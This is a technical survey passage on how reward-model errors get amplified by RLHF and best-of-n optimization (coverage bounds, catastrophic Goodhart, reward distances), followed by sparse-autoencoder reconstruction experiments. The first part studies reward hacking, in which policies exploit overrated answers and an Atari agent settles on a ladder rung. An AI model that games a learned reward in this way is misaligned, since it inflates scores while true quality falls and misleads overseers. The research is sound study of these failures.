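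## What theory says about reward errors and the policies they produce

Reward models raise the same problem as imitation learning, because the text they learn from differs from the text on which their errors matter. A developer trains the reward model on answers from early versions of the policy, then optimizes the policy to give high-scoring answers more often. Some answers score high because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and optimization favours both. An overrated answer may be so rare in the training data that it hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy, yet the optimized policy may give it most of the time.

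### The coverage bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a policy against a learned reward. Let $e$ be the reward model's score for an answer minus the true reward. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data, and $D_\pi$ the distribution that policy $\pi$ produces. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score, then

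$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,e], \qquad w = \frac{D_\pi}{D}$$

The last step is a change of measure. It averages over the training data instead of the policy's answers, and weights each answer by how much more often the policy gives it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]} = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \| D)}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

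The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the variance of $w$ over the training data and is zero when the two distributions are equal. Tang and colleagues describe the square root in front as an amplification factor.

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to 1% of its training answers that deserve 0, and scores the rest exactly right. Its MSE is 0.01, so its root error is 0.1. If the policy then gives only answers from that 1%, those answers become 100 times as common, so $w$ is 100 there and 0 elsewhere. The average of $w^2$ is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, so the amplification factor is 10 and the bound on the error is 1. The actual error is also 1, because the policy has an average score of 1 and a true reward of 0. If the policy gives only half its answers from the bad 1%, the error is 0.5 and the bound is 0.503.

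The bound is tight in this example because the policy chooses exactly the answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A reward model that overrates every answer by 0.1 has the same MSE, but its error on any policy is 0.1. It also causes no regret, since it raises all scores equally. Some errors help reinforcement learning, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

A bound on regret needs one more step. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average score and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true reward. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$,

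$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big]$$

The coverage bound applies to each bracket, so guaranteeing low regret requires training data that cover both the best answers and the answers the optimized policy gives.

Tang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy never gives an answer that has zero probability in the training data, and that the chi-squared divergence is finite. Language models can easily meet the second condition because a softmax never gives a token zero probability, but the divergence may still be very large. The amplification factor is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of $D_\pi$ from $D$, so at 10 nats it is at least 148. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an MSE of 0.01, the bound is useless once the factor reaches 10, which happens by the time the KL reaches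 4.6 nats.

New prompts cause the same problem as new answers. Tang and colleagues show that the amplification factor is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in answers, taken at the worst prompt. If one topic makes up 1% of the prompts in the preference data but all the requests in deployment, the first factor is 10 even if the policy hasn't changed.

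In practice, developers usually cannot compute this MSE from preference data, because pairwise labels determine the scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. They measure accuracy instead, and the bound does not apply to accuracy.

### When a KL penalty is enough

Developers usually try to keep the policy close to the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the average score, equal to $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from that model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study whether this protects the true reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error, and find that whether the penalty protects the true reward depends on the tail of $X$, meaning how fast the probability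 of very large errors falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Gaussian tails are light, while power laws such as $1/t^3$ are heavy.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor raises the error but does not change the distribution of $V$, and the first factor shifts $V$ upward as if there were no error. If both are also Gaussian with mean zero, and $V$ has variance 1 and $X$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal policy at divergence KL improves true value by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}/(1+\sigma^2)}$. At 10 nats, the improvement is 4.5 with no error and 2 with an error variance of 4. Error makes the improvement smaller, but true value still rises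 with more optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, assuming that $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit and the scores are continuous.

The argument fails when $X$ is heavy-tailed because the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is then infinite for every $\beta$. If true value is light-tailed, a heavy-tailed error makes the score heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use this to construct a policy that makes rare, extremely high-scoring answers slightly more common. It raises the share of answers scoring above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, however large $t$ is. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy for $c=10$ under two starting distributions of the score.

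| Threshold $t$ | New share above $t$ | KL, if the tail was $1/t^3$ | KL, if the tail was $e^{-t}$ | Amplification factor, if the tail was $1/t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 316 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats | 3,162 |

With the light tail, the same gain in score always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the required divergence goes to zero, so no KL penalty can prevent the gain. The true value hardly changes, because the policy still gives its old answers almost all the time. If true value lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change to 0.035 at the last threshold. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of an arbitrarily high score and no gain in true value "catastrophic Goodhart". The construction selects answers by score alone, so $V$ and $X$ need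 not be independent. It also applies to language models, because appending a token has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true value may grow too. The construction is impossible if the reward is bounded.

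*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead. Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so it grows with the amplification factor. In the table, that factor rises as the KL divergence falls, so a limit on the factor would exclude these policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit caps the average score when tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, a condition that covers many heavy tails but not power laws. The proof bounds only the score and does not show that the answers improve.

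### How errors depend on true value

The reassuring result for light tails requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate this. Their counterexample gives $V$ a standard normal distribution. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages to zero at every value of $V$. Nearly all of the highest-scoring answers then owe their scores to large errors. Their true value cannot exceed 1, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way, true value stops growing.)

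Other papers study the same question with different criteria. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and gap are both light-tailed. That conclusion cannot extend to the guarantee of unlimited improvement, which fails in the counterexample.

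To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model and the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting model, and the average score would rise by only about 0.026. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted Gaussian curves to the top 20% of scores from a Skywork reward model and found a close match in each of the distributions it sampled.

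These are measurements of the score $U$, not the error $X$. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, and the scores do not show whether errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that heavy optimization lowers true reward.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling limits how far a policy can move from the starting model. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the amplification factor is at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$. For $n = 100$, the last two limits are 3.6 nats and 7.1. In the example where 1% of answers are faulty, the chance that at least one of 100 draws is faulty is 63%. If faulty answers outscore all others, the average error is therefore 0.63, close to the coverage bound of 0.71. *Optimizing the Score, Losing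 Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more generally that finding a rare exploit depends on its starting probability and the number of draws.

Zhang and colleagues show that, for the tails they consider, the average score gained by best-of-n grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This bound is $\sqrt{\log n}$ for Gaussian tails and $(\log n)^2$ for heavy tails with $\theta = 1/2$. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. The bound does rule out runaway scores, but true reward can still fall.

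Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the true reward directly. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at quantile $u$ of the score distribution, so that $u = 0.99$ means a score above 99% of answers. If scores are continuous and candidates are independent, the true reward of best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$, so the top of the curve matters most. A fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ reaches about $1/\delta$.

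What an extreme score reveals depends on the error's tail. Take answers whose true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and add an independent error:

| Distribution of the error | Chance that an answer scoring 10 is good | Chance that an answer scoring 100 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to $1/x^4$ | 60% | 51% |

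A bad answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of only 9. If errors are Gaussian, an error of 9 is far more likely than an error of 10. If they follow a power law, it is only slightly more likely, and the gap shrinks as scores rise. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true rewards and independent errors. As $n$ grows, the expected true reward of the answer chosen by best-of-$n$ approaches the maximum under Gaussian errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to the average of a random answer under heavy-tailed errors.

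The decline in true reward can start very late. In simulations with up to $n = 512$ candidates, true reward rose and then fell when errors followed a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. So a developer can't conclude from a rising curve that a larger $n$ is safe.

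If errors vary more among bad answers than among good ones, even Gaussian errors can push best-of-n below random selection. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have Gaussian scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, accuracy goes to zero as $n$ grows, even when right answers score higher on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

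$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 7 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it gives about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation and does not give the exact $n$ with the highest accuracy.

Gui and colleagues also checked 13 real reward models on five tasks with known answers, giving 65 model-task pairs. In six pairs, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six involved code generation. One of these reward models was Starling-7B, from the same family as the model Kwa and colleagues tested. Its accuracy on code fell by 16.5 percentage points as the number of candidates rose from one to 32. Across all the pairs, the spread of the upper scores was a poor predictor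 of where limiting $n$ would help. Light-tailed scores therefore offer little reassurance unless one also checks whether the highest-scoring answers are right.

### Distances between reward functions

The coverage bound depends on a particular policy, but a developer would like to know before training whether a learned reward is safe to optimize. The squared distance between the learned and true rewards can be a badly misleading guide. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close together but rank policies in opposite order.

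Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define distances that ignore harmless differences. STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. Their setting is a finite environment in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Exactly three kinds of change leave the ranking of all policies the same:

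- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward.

A STARC distance first replaces each reward with a standard representative $c(R)$ that is the same for all rewards differing by shaping or by moving reward between next states. One choice uses the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected future reward from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$:

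$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

Here $S'$ is the random next state. The second step divides $c(R)$ by its length, which removes the scale, and the third measures the distance between the two results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version in which the distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

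Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one and $d$ their STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\hat R$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le B\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R, \hat R)$$

The constant $B$ does not depend on the rewards, so when $d$ is small, moving to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward $\hat R$ loses little true value. A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, also holds for the loss between some pair of policies ranked this way by $\hat R$. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. A large distance can still be a false alarm for a particular training run, which might never reach the bad pair. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

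To compute a STARC distance for a language model, one could treat a whole answer as a single action. Two reward functions then differ harmlessly if they differ only by a separate constant for each prompt and one positive scale for all prompts. For each reward function, a researcher would subtract each prompt's average reward over sampled answers and divide by the overall size of what remains, then compare the results. This requires true rewards for the sampled answers on a scale comparable across prompts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances when data with true rewards exist, but developers usually lack such data for open-ended requests.

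A token-by-token version would also need the expected reward from each partial text, which means sampling many continuations. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) identifies this reliance on value functions as a major drawback. In conversations, or when the model uses tools, the researcher must also be able to sample user replies or tool outputs.

A distance estimated from samples could still miss the errors that matter. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences at more than $10^{2000}$, so any estimate covers almost none of them. If the estimate weights answers by how often the starting model gives them, a rare, badly overrated answer gets almost no weight, and the constant $B$ becomes too large to be useful. Sampling noise adds to this coverage problem. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself for a simulated robot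 arm. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked several rewards in the expected order, with the reversed reward farthest away at 1.71.

### A learned reward that makes the worst policy optimal

The errors so far were arbitrary, but a natural learning procedure can also produce a disastrous reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. If it chooses to move, it reaches an intermediate state with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The intermediate state gives a reward of $-1$ per step, and from there the agent can either stay or move on to a goal with reward $M$. After the goal it returns to the common state. The intermediate state is valuable despite its negative reward,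 because it is the only way to the goal.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, an agent that always moves earns about 0.97 per step on average, which is the best possible. An agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there earns −1, the worst possible.

A developer can learn the reward from a person's choices between pairs of steps. The standard procedure assumes that the person compares only the rewards received in those steps. Marklund and colleagues assume that the person also considers what each step leads to, and they prove that the procedure then learns the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, choices that follow a logistic model with correct values, and comparisons between steps from the same state that together connect all the states.

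In the numerical example, the learned rewards are 0 for the common state, about 97 for the intermediate state and about 99 for the goal. Staying in the intermediate state now earns about 97 per step, while the best real policy earns about 1.9. The optimal policy for the learned reward therefore gets −1, the minimum. Milder confusion between reward and value can also make staying optimal. If the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and value, a weight of just over 2% on value is enough.

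The coverage bound explains the damage. The best real policy spends only about 1% of its time in the intermediate state, so a large error there adds little to the MSE when the data come from that policy. The policy trained on the learned reward spends all its time there, so the amplification factor is about 10.

Potential shaping would have avoided the problem. Like the learned reward, it gives an agent a bonus for reaching a promising state, but it takes the bonus back when the agent leaves and adds nothing while the agent stays. The learned reward gives the bonus again at every step. The procedure's mistake is a wrong assumption about how people choose. Skalse and Abate study a related problem, inferring a reward from an agent's actions, and conclude that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

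Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this small environment, and they expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly. They point to a similar failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

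## Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions

The local rule predicts that two activation errors of the same length can have very different effects on a model's output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make this easy to test, because a researcher can replace the activations in a running model with an SAE's reconstruction and see how the output changes.

### The substitution experiment

The researcher runs the model on a text and records its next-token probabilities at every position. In a second run on the same text, the researcher passes each activation vector $x$ at one layer through the SAE and replaces it with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The remaining layers run as usual. Comparing the two sets of probabilities gives the KL divergence. Comparing only the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next gives the rise in cross-entropy loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse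 Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this rise the splice cost.

The severity of the test depends on which activations are replaced and at how many token positions. A reconstruction of the residual stream replaces the sum of everything the earlier layers computed, while a reconstruction of one MLP's output replaces only one term in that sum and so usually does less damage. The number of positions matters because attention carries an error at one token into the predictions for later tokens.

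### Reconstruction errors and random errors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee ran this experiment on GPT-2 Small and, as a control, also replaced each activation with a random vector at exactly the same distance from the original as the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstructions raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about two to four times as much. The damage therefore depended on more than the length of the error. The whole distribution of divergences shifted, so a few extreme tokens could not explain the difference. When Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random vector, so the cause was not simply errors reinforcing one another across positions.

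The random vectors in this control were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a model may well ignore changes in directions it never uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore built a control with the same spread as real activations. They drew two vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of GPT-2's activations, pointed the error along the difference between them, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. An earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel also matched the covariance, but its errors pointed from the original activation toward a random one. Such an error partly subtracts the original activation, which turned out to do extra damage.

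The new control closed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAEs of several sparsity levels had nearly the same KL divergence as the matched random errors. At other layers, the matched errors generally came closer to the SAE than Gurnee's had, but how much closer varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim report no single figure for the remaining gap. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) later wrote in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect had disappeared, which is a stronger claim than these layer-by-layer results support.

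Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's finding that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than evenly spread noise of the same length, and they explained why. SAE errors are harmful mainly because they lie in the directions that activations normally use, as the matched random errors do. Someone who knows only an SAE's mean squared error and assumes the error is evenly spread noise will still underestimate its effect on the output by a factor of two or more.

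### Small changes with little effect

Errors seem to have little effect on a model's output until they reach a certain length. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the SAE's error at layer 6 from zero to a length of 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The flat start alone is weak evidence of a threshold, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small error's length in any smooth network.

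Distances between activations are more informative, because in a smooth network they should grow in proportion to a small error. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 prompts of ten tokens each and moved the last token's activation, near the start of GPT-2 Small, in steps of 0.5 toward another activation. The activations after the final layer changed slowly at first, then jumped. Researchers call the initial flat stretch an activation plateau. The steepest change came on average after a distance of about 21, for activations with a typical length of 56. The plateau was flatter around activations the model had produced than around random points with the same mean and covariance or artificial combinations of SAE features.

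*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same behaviour in the larger OLMo-7B as regions with boundaries. A path between the activations of two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switch sign along the way. Untrained networks have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and with model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a researcher can rotate an activation, without changing its length, before later layers respond. The angle depends on the direction of rotation. Plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, as one would expect if those layers corrected small errors.

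This seems to conflict with Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's finding that the errors of early-layer SAEs in Llama-3-8B grew sharply within a block or two. Both results can hold if those errors were already large enough to fall outside the plateau. Plateaus also make mean squared error harder to interpret, because halving an error that is already within the plateau barely improves the output, while a small reduction that brings an error back inside the plateau can restore the original prediction.

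### How well length predicts the damage

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether longer errors change the loss more, by adding random errors of different lengths to the outputs of MLP layers. The longest errors in each batch were about fourteen times as long as the shortest, but length correlated only weakly with the change in loss. Depending on its direction, an error could have up to 1,000 times the effect of another of the same length.

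The gradient-weighted distance $|\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta|$ was a better predictor, where $\delta$ is here the activation error and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. It depends only on the component of the error along the gradient. It worked best for small errors and in later layers, as expected of a first-order approximation. But it predicts only the change in loss, and predicting KL divergence still requires the quadratic form from the local rule.

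Engels and colleagues split SAE error into a linear and a nonlinear part. They fitted the best linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error, using about 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. The linear error is the part that the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Across SAEs for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. In the middle layers, widening an SAE at a fixed sparsity reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part contains few features that a larger SAE could still learn.

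They then added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore contributes to the loss, and a wider SAE of the same kind may never remove that contribution.

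The size of the reconstruction error also predicted damage well in OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of increasing width while holding the number of active features fixed. KL divergence and the rise in loss both closely followed a power law in mean squared error.

These results can be reconciled with the weak correlations that Olmo and colleagues found. Those correlations concern individual errors on individual tokens, where direction varies enormously, while Gao's curve and Engels's comparison use averages over many tokens. If every SAE in a series makes errors with a similar mix of directions, the mix affects them all alike and only the size of the errors differs. The power law should then fail when the mix changes, and Gao and colleagues found two such failures. At the same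 mean squared error and sparsity, TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features, raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. The law also broke when Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and KL divergence can rank methods in opposite orders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested two sparse replacements for MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B. One was a transcoder, a sparse network that resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The other kept the MLP's own most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and multiplied the result by a trained matrix. The neurons had a much higher FVU than the transcoder but a lower KL divergence, and other models showed the same pattern. Adding extra terms reduced the neurons' FVU without improving KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski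 conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the matrix partly on KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct. Without the matrix, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures.

### A nearly perfect score with a third of the content missing

Delisle and Tan found another weakness of FVU in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of all activation variance along a single direction. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost exactly, so nearly all of their error lay in other directions. FVU divides the error by the total variance, which that single direction makes very large, so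 FVU can be low even when an SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. An SAE that fails to explain a third of that variance therefore has an FVU of about 0.04%. Delisle and Tan's measurements match this, with 99.96% of variance explained overall but 33% unexplained outside the dominant direction. Released SAEs can be less affected, because some developers normalize activations before training. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the reported figure.

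The small share of variance outside the dominant direction matters to the output. Delisle and Tan removed important features from the reconstruction one at a time, first completely and then only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, removing only that part raised the loss by 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole feature. They also trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction and added it back unchanged afterwards. In models where the direction dominates, this reduced the loss increase from splicing in the reconstruction by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Ignoring the first token of each text is simpler but unreliable. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

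### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

Measuring the loss avoids these problems with variance, but the usual metric, loss recovered, also has an inflated denominator. It compares the spliced model with an ablated model, which has its activations set to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this baseline.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3 and the ablated model 13. The loss recovered is

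$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

A rise of one nat means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, on geometric average over the text. The score still makes the reconstruction look good because the ablated model is so bad. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, assigning equal probabilities to every token would give a loss of 10.8, which is better than the ablated model's 13. The table keeps the original model's loss at 2 and the ablated model's at 13.

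| Loss of the spliced model | Loss recovered | Average factor by which the correct token's probability falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 95% | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 91% | 2.7 |
| 7.5 | 50% | 245 |
| 10.8 (blind guessing) | 20% | about 6,800 |

Most SAEs that anyone would consider using fall in the top few rows, where the score changes little. Reducing the loss from 3 to 2.5 halves the damage but improves the score by less than five percentage points.

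Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale, the amount of pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. They inserted their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the original and ablated losses were 11 nats apart, as in the example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.2 nats, and reducing loss by that much takes a lot of pretraining compute.

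The compute figure is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside a large developer have. The figure also only restates the average loss, so it does not show which abilities were damaged by replacing activations with reconstructions. GPT-4 with reconstructed activations may behave differently from a weaker model that has the same loss.

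### Replacing many layers at once

An SAE at one layer explains only one stage of the computation. To follow a model's reasoning from input to output, researchers need to replace many layers, and each replacement after the first receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured the combined effect of replacing 32 MLPs with transcoders trained to reproduce their outputs in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The model starts from noise and refines a compressed version of the image, the latent, in four passes through the same network. The replaced MLPs were the image and text MLPs in 16 of the network's 57 blocks. Individually the transcoders fitted well, leaving a fraction of 0.04 to 0.30 of the variance unexplained for the image MLPs and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text MLPs. With all 32 in place during all four passes, the final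 latent had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original over 512 prompts, and a mean squared error of 0.48. The images kept their composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

Researchers who trace circuits usually avoid this drift with a local replacement model. They run the original model on one prompt, record each transcoder's error, and add the recorded errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns. By construction, the replacement model reproduces the original on that prompt, apart from rounding. Mazur and colleagues found that even rounding differences could grow. When they used the local replacement in only the last of the four passes, the mean squared error in the final latent was 0.00008. When they used it in only the first pass, the error was 0.025, about 300 times as large, because the three later passes amplified the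 difference.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several later MLPs, are a common tool for tracing circuits. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a language model with all its MLP outputs replaced by the transcoders' reconstructions has the same top prediction as the original on only about half of test prompts. Adding back the recorded errors and freezing attention can make it match the original exactly. An explanation based on this corrected model can therefore attribute part of the computation to error terms that nobody has interpreted.

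The damage also depends on which activations the researcher replaces. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that classifies images using patch tokens and one special token that summarizes the image. Replacing every MLP's output for the summary token left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at about 61%. Doing the same for the patch tokens lowered accuracy from 61.65% to 51.12%, but replacing only the last layers made almost no difference. Replacing the patch tokens' outputs changes many more vectors, and errors from early layers have more layers to spread through.

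*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for adapters that make one model's MLP layers imitate those of a reasoning model. Replacing only some of the layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them, and the divergence fell steadily as more of the original layers were restored. Errors therefore added up across layers, but later adapters were not compensating for the errors of earlier ones, so the output of the full replacement did not mask larger errors inside the model.

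### A reconstruction that predicts better than the original

All these comparisons assume that the original model's loss is the best a reconstruction can achieve. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report an SAE whose reconstructions give a lower loss. For each token, their method estimates how much the activation at each of several layers contributes to the prediction, then reconstructs only the activation with the highest estimate. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, the spliced model's loss was 0.20 nats lower than the original's, which gives a loss recovered of 103%. The loss also fell in three other models, of up to 8 billion parameters.

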